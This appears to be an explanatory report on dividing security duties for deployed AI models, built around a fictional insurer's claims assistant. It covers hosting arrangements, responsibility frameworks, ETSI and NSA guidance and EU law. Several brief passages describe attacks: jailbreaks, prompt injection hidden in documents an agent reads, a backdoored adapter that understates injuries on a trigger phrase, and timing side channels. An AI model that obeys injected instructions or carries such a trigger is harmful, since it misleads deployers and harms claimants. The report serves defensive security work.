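# Securing deployed AI models: responsibilities, updates and retirement in self-hosted, SaaS and cloud-platform deployments

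## Parties, components and deployment arrangements

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a set of computer files. Most of their bulk is weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the rest is code. To make the model usable, somebody has to load the files onto a machine, keep the machine running and let other programs send it requests. This work is called deployment, and it can take place in the data centre of the company that trained the model, in that of a large cloud company, or in the user's own building.

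The same model may run in self-hosted, SaaS and cloud-platform deployments, but the parties' powers over it differ in each. A company that runs a model on its own server can read every request, replace the model and shut it down, while a company that rents access can do little more than stop sending requests. Security depends on who holds these powers, because a party can fix only the flaws it has access to and act only on the misuse it can see.

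### One request, step by step

A fictional European insurer is building a claims assistant. When a claims handler opens a file on a broken wrist, the assistant summarises the documents, finds the relevant policy clauses and drafts a reply for the handler to correct. Many real insurers are at a similar stage. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, collected answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

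When the handler asks for a summary, the insurer's application first builds the prompt, the text sent to the model, by joining the insurer's standing instructions, the handler's question and the documents in the file, including a doctor's letter. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this step context assembly in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on rented models. They point out that this step has a weakness, because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and nothing in current models enforces a boundary between the insurer's instructions and a sentence in the doctor's letter.

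The application then sends the prompt to an API (application programming interface), an address at which one program can call another. A gateway receives the request, checks the caller's credentials, enforces usage limits, counts tokens for billing and passes the request on. Zhou and colleagues note that the customer can see what happens behind the gateway only through the gateway itself. The insurer therefore relies on the gateway's reports to learn which model answered and how many tokens it used.

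The inference server is the software behind the gateway that loads the model's weights and answers requests. "Inference" means running a trained model, which is usually done on graphics chips or other accelerators. These are expensive, so to keep them busy the server batches requests from several customers and reuses stored intermediate results when two prompts begin the same way. Sharing lowers the cost, but it also lets one customer's traffic affect another's response times, and researchers have used such timing differences to infer other customers' prompts.

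Safeguard classifiers are separate models that check text for signs of misuse. They can screen the request before the main model sees it and the answer before the user does. Microsoft describes filtering both in its own services. Some safeguards send a flagged request to a different model instead of just blocking it, so the answer may not come from the model named in the request. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) explained that harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health would be answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at the older model's price. The claims assistant's request would also go to the older model if a classifier wrongly flagged a doctor's letter. Anthropic acknowledged the same month that many users found the safeguards too broad.

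The answer returns to the handler's screen, and the exchange is logged. A log can record metadata (the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the request succeeded), and it can also contain copies of the prompt and answer, including the doctor's letter. A company can hold the metadata without the copies, so a contract that mentions "logging" without specifying which kind leaves it unclear whether the text is kept.

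### The parties

The model creator trained the model and decides whether to release its weights. The deployer, which is the insurer in the example, uses the model in its own product or operations. The infrastructure provider supplies the machines and sometimes the inference server.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models and rents out the machines they run on. An insurer with its own data centre is its own infrastructure provider, and if it trains a model from scratch it becomes a creator as well.

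The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, divides responsibilities more finely. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) assigns duties to eight roles and treats serving a model as a separate job from training it and from maintaining the physical machines. This separation matters because in some products Anthropic now operates the inference server on machines that belong to Amazon. Because of such products, a simple choice between "in the cloud" and "on our own servers" no longer describes every deployment.

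### Five arrangements

Zhou and colleagues sort deployments into four forms: public API, private deployment, deployment through an intermediary, and deployment spread over several parties' machines. They define the "provider" as whoever owns or licenses the model and runs everything up to the gateway. That definition is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it is too broad for working out who can patch or withdraw a model, because it covers both the company that trained the model and the cloud company that hosts a copy. This section uses five arrangements that distinguish the two companies.

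In (a), the creator's own service, the creator keeps the weights, runs the server and sells access through its own API. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models this way. The deployer gets a key and an address, and the creator can withdraw a model within hours. Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer.

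In arrangement (b), the creator runs the model and the deployer buys the service through a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud), which handles login and billing. Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of models, both work this way.

With (c), a hyperscaler-run service, the creator gives the hyperscaler a copy of the model, and the hyperscaler hosts and runs it. The main example is Claude in Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many creators. AWS's *Data protection* describes how this works. In each region, AWS keeps one "model deployment account" per creator, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. After a creator delivers a model, AWS copies the creator's software into that account. The creator cannot enter the account, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.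 It also has only indirect control over the model. In June, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 on Bedrock because it could not switch the model off itself, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

Open weights, which anyone may download and run, make (d) possible. The deployer runs the model on machines it owns or rents. It chooses the inference server, installs the patches, holds the logs and can retrain the model. The creator has no technical control over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. Open-weight models can also be used through a hosted service. Bedrock, for example, serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. An insurer that calls them there is using a hyperscaler-run service, but it could run the same weights elsewhere if AWS dropped them.

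In the rarest arrangement, (e), the creator licenses closed weights to run in the customer's own environment. Google, for example, currently sells Gemini 2.5 Flash for its Distributed Cloud product line. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, Google supplies and manages the software, and the data stay on the customer's premises. Google requires an exact hardware configuration of one Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators and two terabytes of memory. A Google technician installs the software on site.

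The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. These rely on remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what software a machine is running so that another party can check it. Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection for these checks, and if contact fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google presents this as a security check, but it would also let Google shut down a model on hardware that the customer owns and keeps on site, by not responding for about half an hour. Google also offers an "air-gapped" version that runs fully disconnected on machines Google supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*), and it could not shut down that version this way.

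| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the server | Who sees the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Creator's own service | Creator | Creator | Creator | Creator | Creator |
| (b) Creator-run service bought through a hyperscaler | Creator | Creator | Creator; requests pass through the hyperscaler's gateway | Creator | Creator; the hyperscaler can refuse the login |
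| (c) Hyperscaler-run service | Hyperscaler, with a copy from the creator | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Creator supplies a new version, hyperscaler installs it | Hyperscaler, by its own decision or at the creator's request |
| (d) Open weights run by the deployer | Deployer, and anyone else who downloads them | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer; the owner of any rented machines |
| (e) Closed weights in the customer's environment | Creator, in a sealed copy on the deployer's hardware | Creator's software on the deployer's hardware | Deployer | Creator | Deployer; the creator, while the machine depends on its checks |

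"Sees the prompts" means that a party's systems handle the text in readable form. Whether the party also stores the text, or lets staff read it, varies by product and even by model. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not retain prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. It keeps prompts to the Fable 5 models for up to 30 days and may review them itself. This replaced a disputed June 2026 rule under which the prompts went to Anthropic. The last column covers the power to take the model away from a deployer that still wants it, not the deployer's own ability to stop sending requests. AWS has this power over both models and individual customers. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it reserves the right to suspend anyone who breaks its terms or fails to answer its questions about suspected abuse.

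### Two ways to buy Claude from Amazon

Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Amazon Bedrock are easy to confuse because a developer can log in to either with the same AWS identity and the charges for both appear on an AWS bill. They differ in what happens after login. The table draws on comparisons that Anthropic and AWS each publish.

| | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
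| Login | AWS identity | AWS identity |
| Bill | AWS, through its Marketplace | AWS |
| Operator of the model | Anthropic | AWS |
| Rate limits | Anthropic | AWS |
| Processor of prompts and answers | Anthropic | AWS |
| New features | Usually the same day as on Anthropic's own API | On Bedrock's release schedule |
| Inside AWS's compliance programmes and audit reports | No | Yes |

A request to Claude Platform on AWS goes first to an AWS gateway. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the gateway obtains a signed token confirming the caller's identity and forwards it to Anthropic, whose systems run the model. The response includes two reference numbers, one for AWS support and one for Anthropic support. The customer must also accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, and signing up creates a new Anthropic account. Bedrock customers don't need an Anthropic account,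 and Anthropic's staff can't access the machines that process these customers' requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*.

The location of the machines does not distinguish the two services, though it may once have done so. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* stated that customers' data would leave the AWS boundary. But for workspaces (which customers use to organize their projects) created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store the content. Both services may now run on Amazon's machines, although a different company operates each one.

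Product names are also an unreliable guide to who operates a model. "Claude in Microsoft Foundry" divides responsibilities in the same way as the other service, despite having a name like "Claude in Amazon Bedrock". The model runs in Microsoft's data centres and uses Microsoft's login and billing, but Microsoft states that Anthropic operates it, processes the data and is responsible for meeting the promised service level. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes the same division and mentions a second version that Anthropic hosts itself.

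In data protection law, a "data processor" is a party that handles personal data on another's behalf. Anthropic and AWS do not quite agree on who fills this role for Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic names itself as the processor of prompts and answers and assigns AWS only billing and identity data. AWS lists both companies as data processors without dividing the data between them. Both descriptions can be right if AWS is a processor only for the billing and identity data, but an insurer sending medical letters through the service would still want the contract to say so. Any audit reports the insurer already holds for AWS do not cover this product, and AWS makes customers solely responsible for their own checks of it.

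### "SaaS", resellers and gateways

CoSAI sorts AI deployments into three categories that cloud buyers already used. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application that a vendor runs, platform as a service (PaaS) is a set of running components to build on, and infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is bare rented machines. CoSAI classifies ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as SaaS, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as PaaS, and a model that a customer installs on a rented server as IaaS. Microsoft likewise classifies its Azure OpenAI Service as PaaS and its Security Copilot as SaaS.

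People also use "SaaS" more loosely for a plain model API, which is fair because the customer is renting software that somebody else runs. However, an insurer that calls a model API writes the prompts and picks the model itself. If it buys a finished claims application, the vendor makes those choices, and the product may use any of the five arrangements without the insurer knowing which. Brand names add to the confusion because "Claude" is a chat application, a family of models and an API, and AWS Marketplace sells the chat application too. The terms "application" and "model API" are therefore less ambiguous than "SaaS".

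Resellers and third-party gateways add an intermediary to one of the five arrangements rather than forming a sixth. For example, Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Platform on AWS lists OpenRouter, which gives developers a single address for many companies' models, as a customer. A prompt from an OpenRouter user can therefore pass through OpenRouter, then AWS, then Anthropic. An intermediary can read the prompt and could send it to a cheaper model than the one the customer is billed for. Zhou and colleagues warn that without extra mechanisms the customer cannot verify which model answered.

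A deployer can also run its own gateway, which adds no outside party that can read the prompts. The gateway that Sambi announced for Google's on-premises product records every call and picks a model for each request by cost, speed and accuracy, so the application no longer determines which model it uses.

### The insurer's options

EIOPA (2026) reports that European insurers rely heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others have trained. According to the law firm DLA Piper's reading of the same survey, insurers tend to buy off-the-shelf products for general office work, but prefer to build their own applications on third-party or open-source models for core processes, where they hope to gain an edge over competitors. Claims handling is a core process, so the fictional insurer builds its own assistant and has to decide where the model behind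 it will run.

The organization considers using the creator's own service, using a service run by a hyperscaler, or running an open-weights model on its own machines. It rules out a service that the creator runs and offers through a hyperscaler, because the creator would still run the model and read the prompts, as in the creator's own service. It also rules out licensed closed weights, because it does not want to buy an eight-accelerator server to Google's specification for one assistant.

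If the insurer uses the model creator's own service, the doctor's letter goes to the company that trained the model. The insurer gets new models and features first, but if that company withdraws a model, the assistant has to move to another or stop working. On Bedrock, the letter goes to AWS, which may already host the insurer's other systems, and the creator does not see it. However, the insurer has to wait for any models or features AWS has not yet installed. If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the letter stays within the company and nobody outside can switch the model off. The insurer then also needs staff who can patch an inference server, notice misuse of the assistant, and decide when the model is too old to keep.

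## Dividing security duties between the parties

A party can be responsible for a security failure in three senses: it had control, meaning it could have prevented or fixed the problem; it had the duty, meaning a law, a contract or a company rule gave it the task; or it bears the loss. Each sense can point to a different party. CoSAI describes a national airline whose chatbot made a customer a promise that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. A Canadian court made the airline pay $812.02. The loss fell on the airline, but that does not establish who could have corrected the model behind the chatbot.

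Published schemes for dividing security work mainly set out who is responsible for which tasks. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts, and advises companies to cover both in their agreements with suppliers. The insurer can therefore learn from a supplier's chart of responsibilities which tasks it must handle itself, but not who pays if medical letters leak anyway.

### Shared responsibility, from cloud to AI

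Cloud companies divided security work with their customers before they sold generative AI. *The Customer's Responsibility in the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model*, a guide from the IT auditors' association ISACA, describes the usual "shared responsibility" model. The cloud company looks after the buildings, the infrastructure and the host operating system, which runs directly on the physical machines. The customer looks after its applications and any guest operating systems, which run inside the virtual machines it rents. The split varies with the service. For example, a customer has to patch an operating system if it rents bare machines, but not if it rents a finished application.

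Microsoft extends this model to AI with three layers. The platform layer contains the model, the machines and the built-in filters. The application layer is the program that builds prompts and connects the model to other data. In the insurer's case, this is the claims assistant. The usage layer covers the people who work with the assistant and their accounts, devices and training. Under Microsoft's rule, security responsibilities "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks", though a provider may let customers adjust some controls. For example, the insurer could choose the settings of a filter that Microsoft runs.

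Microsoft also advises companies to start with finished applications such as its own Copilot, because these leave the customer the least to design and secure. The advice is sensible for a company without specialists, but Microsoft sells these applications, and customers who use them have fewer ways to fix problems themselves.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, published an early proposal for generative AI. In *Generative AI*, Manral (2023) divided security work between an "AI service provider" and an "AI service user". On rented infrastructure, the user chooses, trains and hosts the model. On a platform, the provider hosts and secures the model, while the user secures the application. With a finished application, the provider is responsible for the model, but the user is still responsible for application security and much of the prompt filtering. This is odd because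 the user usually can't change the application's code. The proposal also has only one kind of provider, so it offers no way to divide tasks between Anthropic and AWS when both help provide the same service.

The CSA's later scheme does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) has five roles:

- the model provider, which trains and distributes the model
- the orchestrated service provider, which runs the platform through which customers use models
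- the application provider
- the AI customer
- the cloud service provider, which supplies the infrastructure

For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic is the model provider and AWS is both the orchestrated service provider and the cloud service provider. The insurer is the application provider and the customer. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version of the matrix, which has 247 controls with ownership information and separate guidance for each role. Thirteen of them form the model security domain. The others include ordinary work such as guarding data centres and managing encryption keys, which AI systems need as much as other software does.

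CoSAI adds a rule that every component should have exactly one accountable party, because otherwise each supplier can blame another. Its example is an attacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the trick, and the platform provider for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for the input checks and data access controls, and the company that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach.

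CoSAI does not follow its own rule everywhere. Its summary table marks three of the five layers of a platform service as "shared" for the customer. For rented infrastructure, it marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although the legend's definitions of these terms are mutually exclusive. The insurer would do better to use CoSAI's more detailed tables, which list each side's tasks.

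### The roles in ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, one of three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, usually known by its number, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard sets out 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

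ETSI names five groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System Operators deploy it and keep it running. Data Custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Affected Entities are people and technologies that don't use the system but may be affected by it.

The insurer is a System Operator and the Data Custodian for its claims files. It is also a Developer because it built the claims assistant, even though it did not train the model. Its claims handlers are End-users. The claimant with the broken wrist should be an Affected Entity, but ETSI's definition covers those "not directly affected" by the system or by decisions based on its output. Taken literally, that excludes a claimant whose payment depends on the assistant's summary, which ETSI can hardly have intended.

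There is no separate role for the infrastructure provider. Cloud companies appear mainly in provision 5.2.2-6, which recommends that Developers and System Operators who use "cloud service operators" make sure their contracts support compliance. The customer must also carry out due diligence on an external provider (5.1.2-7) and should obtain assurance that an outside party responsible for a risk can deal with it (5.1.3-3).

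The standard still covers some cloud companies because ETSI counts a business that deploys models for others under contract as a System Operator. AWS plausibly qualifies when it runs Claude on Bedrock. A company that only rents out GPU servers does not, although a flaw in its host system could expose the insurer's prompts. Any security duty it owes the insurer has to come from the contract or other law.

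Unlike ETSI, some other bodies treat infrastructure separately. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, divides the AI supply chain into three pillars: computing capacity, models with their software libraries, and data. It notes that each pillar has its own players. The CSA goes further and publishes guidelines for the cloud provider alone.

### The NSA guidance and what followed

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is narrower. It addresses organisations that run externally developed AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, and excludes those that use AI systems deployed by others. The guidance therefore applies if the insurer runs an open-weight model, and much of it applies if the insurer runs a licensed closed-weight model on its own hardware. It offers little to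 a customer of Anthropic's API or Bedrock.

Within that scope, it is more practical than the ETSI standard. The agencies advise putting one person in charge of both AI security and the organisation's general cybersecurity. They say staff should inspect an imported model in a separate, secure environment before using it, fully evaluate a new version before switching to it, and be able to cut all incoming connections to the model in a major incident.

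The agencies also tell the deployer to require a threat model from the system's primary developer, which describes who might attack the system and how. A paying customer can make this a condition of purchase, but an insurer that downloads open weights under a public licence usually can't, and has to rely on whatever the creator has published.

Several documents have appeared since April 2024, including ANSSI's risk analysis, which accompanied the Paris AI summit of 2025. The UK government wrote a code of practice on AI security and, according to its *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, intended it as the basis for a global ETSI standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025, a guide to applying it in May and the full European standard in December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard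 to the UK code and to earlier British and American guidelines on secure AI development. The NSA guidance expands on those earlier guidelines, so it agrees with the standard on much of the substance. The main change for the insurer is that ETSI's requirements also cover companies that use rented models. ETSI (2026) announced in January that a further report will apply the standard to generative AI.

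### Eleven controls in five arrangements

None of these schemes uses the five arrangements described earlier. The matrix below applies Microsoft's rule to those arrangements, giving each control to the party that can carry it out. A contract may assign some of the duties differently. The fine-tuning row applies only where the service allows fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen data. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

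| Control | (a) Creator's own service | (b) Creator-run, bought through a hyperscaler | (c) Hyperscaler-run | (d) Open weights run by the deployer | (e) Closed weights on the deployer's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the machines | Creator; owner of any rented machines | Creator; owner of any rented machines | Hyperscaler | Deployer; owner of any rented machines | Deployer |
| Patch the inference server | Creator | Creator | Hyperscaler | Deployer | Creator |
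| Protect the weights from theft | Creator | Creator | Hyperscaler | Deployer, for its own fine-tuned version | Creator seals them; deployer guards the hardware |
| Correct a flaw in the model | Creator | Creator | Creator supplies a new version; hyperscaler installs it | Deployer | Creator |
| Filter prompts and answers | Creator; deployer can add filters | Creator; deployer can add filters | Hyperscaler; deployer can add filters | Deployer | Deployer; creator, for filters in its software |
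| Keep access keys secret | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Limit the rate of requests | Creator | Creator | Hyperscaler | Deployer | Deployer |
| Restrict the data and tools the application can reach | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Log use and look for misuse | Creator and deployer | Creator and deployer | Hyperscaler and deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
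| Vet fine-tuning data and adapters | Deployer for the data; creator for the adapter | Deployer for the data; creator for the adapter | Deployer for the data; hyperscaler for the adapter | Deployer | Deployer for the data; creator for the adapter |
| Test a new version before relying on it | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Whichever arrangement it chooses, the insurer is responsible for keeping its keys secret, restricting what the assistant can reach and testing new versions. If it uses the creator's own service, it also shares responsibility for filtering, logging and fine-tuning. If it runs open weights, it has some responsibility for all eleven controls, even if it rents the machines.

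### Four incidents

If a programmer at the insurer accidentally publishes the claims assistant's API key, a stranger can send requests with it. The insurer is responsible for keeping the key secret. Under provision 5.4.2-1, it must also log what its system and users do, but the stranger's requests don't pass through the claims assistant, so they don't appear in the assistant's logs. Only the company running the API sees them, and it may not know that they are illegitimate. Detecting the theft quickly may require both companies' records.

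The company running the API can also limit the damage. Provision 5.2.2-2 requires a Developer that offers an API to outside customers to protect it against attacks, for example by limiting the rate of requests. This clearly covers Anthropic's own service. On Bedrock, however, AWS offers the API but did not develop Claude. The requirement applies to AWS only if building the service around the model counts as creating or adapting an AI system. The matrix assigns responsibility for rate limits to whoever can set them, so the assignment does not depend on this question.

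A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its creator trained it to refuse. Suppose a claims handler uses one to make the assistant write fake medical evidence. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires both Developers and System Operators to make sure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks. But ETSI also accepts in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, so the duty is better understood as requiring serious effort than as a guarantee.

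On the creator's own service, the creator can retrain the model or adjust its classifiers, while the insurer can narrow what the assistant does and deal with the handler. With open weights, the insurer has both jobs. CoSAI makes the model provider responsible for built-in guardrails even on rented infrastructure, but a creator can't reach a downloaded copy. The insurer can change that copy, at least in principle, though it may not employ anyone who could retrain the model safely.

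Responsibility is clearest in the matrix for **an unpatched inference server**. If a fix for a serious flaw is available but hasn't been installed, the party running the server was responsible for installing it, whatever the arrangement. In its May 2025 guide, ETSI gives the example of a chatbot company that patches critical flaws in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days.

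ETSI's provision 5.4.1-1 requires Developers to supply security updates where possible and to notify System Operators. It fits open weights less well because a fix for the inference server may come from a software project with no connection to the model's creator, so the insurer has to follow that project's announcements itself.

The insurer runs an open-weight model and downloads an adapter advertised as producing better medical summaries. The adapter's publisher has secretly trained it to understate injuries whenever a certain phrase appears. Under 5.2.4-1.2, Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a recipient check whether a file has changed. A matching hash would show that the insurer has the publisher's file, but not that the publisher was honest. A scan for malicious code could also miss the problem, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights.

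The insurer controls whether to load the adapter, so under the matrix it is responsible for vetting the file. ETSI requires it to rerun evaluations on the model (5.2.3-3) and, if the adapter is poorly documented, to justify the choice in writing (5.2.3-2) and add mitigating controls (5.2.3-2.1). In ETSI's guide, a company in a similar position tries a poorly documented fraud-detection model on low-risk cases first and hires former members of its development team to help with testing. Even so, the insurer could carry out these duties and still accept the adapter, because an ordinary test would miss the poisoned behaviour if it never included the trigger phrase.

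### Should duty follow control?

Microsoft's rule describes where duties generally fall. The case that they *should* fall there has four premises:

1. A security task protects nobody unless some party carries it out.
2. A party can carry out a task only if it has the necessary access.
3. For each task in a given arrangement, there is an identifiable party with that access.
4. That party can act faster and at lower cost than one that has to ask somebody else.

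It follows, on this view, that the duty should go to the party with access.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. They rule out, for example, making Anthropic patch Bedrock's servers, which it can't access. But they don't help when several parties have access. The third premise clearly holds for the unpatched server. It is harder to apply to the stolen key because the insurer and the API's operator each see only part of what happened, though dividing the incident into smaller tasks, as CoSAI does, mostly solves this. The fourth premise is a claim about how organisations behave, and it is the weakest. The argument also leaves open who should pay for the harm. A small company may be the only one able to install a patch but unable to compensate everyone harmed if it forgets.

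One objection is that the party in control may lack the information to use that control well. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, argue that AI developers often leave security to end users who can't fully assess the risks. In one product they tested, the development team treated a user's decision to start an AI agent as consent to everything the agent then did. The testers showed that an attacker could hide instructions that the agent would read in text that looked harmless to a human reviewer. The user could choose whether to start the agent but had no good way of knowing when not to, which is much the same problem that the insurer with the poisoned adapter has.

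Customers also have trouble verifying what suppliers promise. The insurer, for example, can't watch AWS patch a server. ETSI's guide suggests asking providers for evidence of compliance or, for a small organisation, having the provider fill in a simple self-assessment checklist. The checklist offers some assurance because a supplier that lies on it may face consequences, but it doesn't independently verify the supplier's answers.

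ETSI recommends, but does not require, that cloud contracts support compliance, and a small deployer with little bargaining power may have to accept the standard terms or go without the service. In the guide's example, a model provider refuses to put certain protections in the contract, so the chatbot's developers switch to another provider whose terms already include them. That works if a suitable competitor exists and switching is affordable.

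Provision 5.1.3-2 is ETSI's best answer to the information problem. If Developers identify a security threat that they can't resolve, they must tell System Operators, who must tell End-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. ETSI's guide gives an example very similar to the claims assistant. An application that summarises documents may be vulnerable to instructions hidden in them, so its developers warn the operators, who can then add checks on incoming PDFs. An insurer that received this warning could screen doctors' letters before they reached the model.

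This is an improvement because it gives the party in control some of the knowledge it needs. But it covers only threats that the Developer has found. An honest publisher who unknowingly trained the adapter on poisoned data would have no threat to report, and a dishonest one would ignore the requirement. The details of the warning are also only recommended, so a vague notice could satisfy the requirement.

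A creator can email the customers of its own API, but it may not know who uses its model through Bedrock or who has downloaded its open weights. A public notice is then the practical option, and the insurer has to look for it. System Operators have no matching duty to report attacks to Developers, although both must publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. If the insurer discovers a new jailbreak, it can fix its own assistant without telling anyone.

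Provision 5.1.3-2 doesn't help a customer verify a promise or negotiate a contract. Verification depends on audits and technical evidence. A small deployer that can't negotiate needs either competition between suppliers or legal duties that apply whatever the contract says.

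## What the law requires of each party

Some security duties apply to a company regardless of its contracts. For the insurer, most come from three EU laws. The AI Act regulates companies that supply AI models and companies that build or use applications on top of them. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. None of these laws refers to the five arrangements, so the insurer has to work out its legal role in each arrangement.

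### Model creators under the AI Act

The AI Act calls a company that develops a model and supplies it in the EU a "provider", which here means the model creator. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the indicative test for a general-purpose model is that its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or audio. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

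Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and Mayer Brown notes that the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

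"Adequate" is vague, so most large creators rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The security commitment ends once the creator publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't cover a model less capable than one anyone can already download. There is little point in guarding public weights, but the creator's other Article 55 duties continue if an open-weight model carries systemic risk.

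Anthropic is still the provider of Claude on Bedrock, so it keeps the Article 55 duty even though it can't inspect the machines. On Bedrock, it can meet that duty only through its choice of AWS and the terms of their contract. The Act doesn't specify how much checking this requires.

### The insurer's assistant under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes a model from an "AI system", which is roughly the application around it. Even if Anthropic or AWS runs the model, the insurer is the claims assistant's provider as well as its deployer, because it developed the assistant and put it into service under its own name. How much this matters depends on whether the assistant is high-risk.

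One group of high-risk systems is those intended for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives insurance pricing as an example, but for insurance, the Annex covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Summarising claims documents isn't listed, but the assistant would become high-risk if the insurer started using its summaries of doctors' letters to set renewal prices for health policies.

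The insurer's own documentation can also affect whether the assistant counts as high-risk. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses is taken to intend those uses too. The insurer should therefore state in the assistant's instructions that nobody may use it for pricing. A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk. Under the draft, a tool that directs an underwriter to relevant data could qualify, but one that recommends a specific decision could not.

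If the assistant did become high-risk, Article 26 would require the insurer, as deployer, to:

- follow the instructions for use and assign trained people to oversee the system
- monitor it, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

The insurer controls all of the logs if it runs an open-weight model itself, but only its own application's logs if it rents a service. As provider, it would also have to meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity, which is difficult if another company can replace the model.

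These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Every provider and deployer must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff, though the amended duty doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

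The omnibus also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the start date, the Act's duties for such systems apply only once its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to put off updates. An insurer with a health-pricing tool could run the same open weights for years and stay exempt, whereas a customer of a rented service must change models whenever the provider retires the old one. It is unsettled whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. The Commission plans guidelines on the related concept of "substantial modification", according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

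### Fine-tuning and changes of purpose

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

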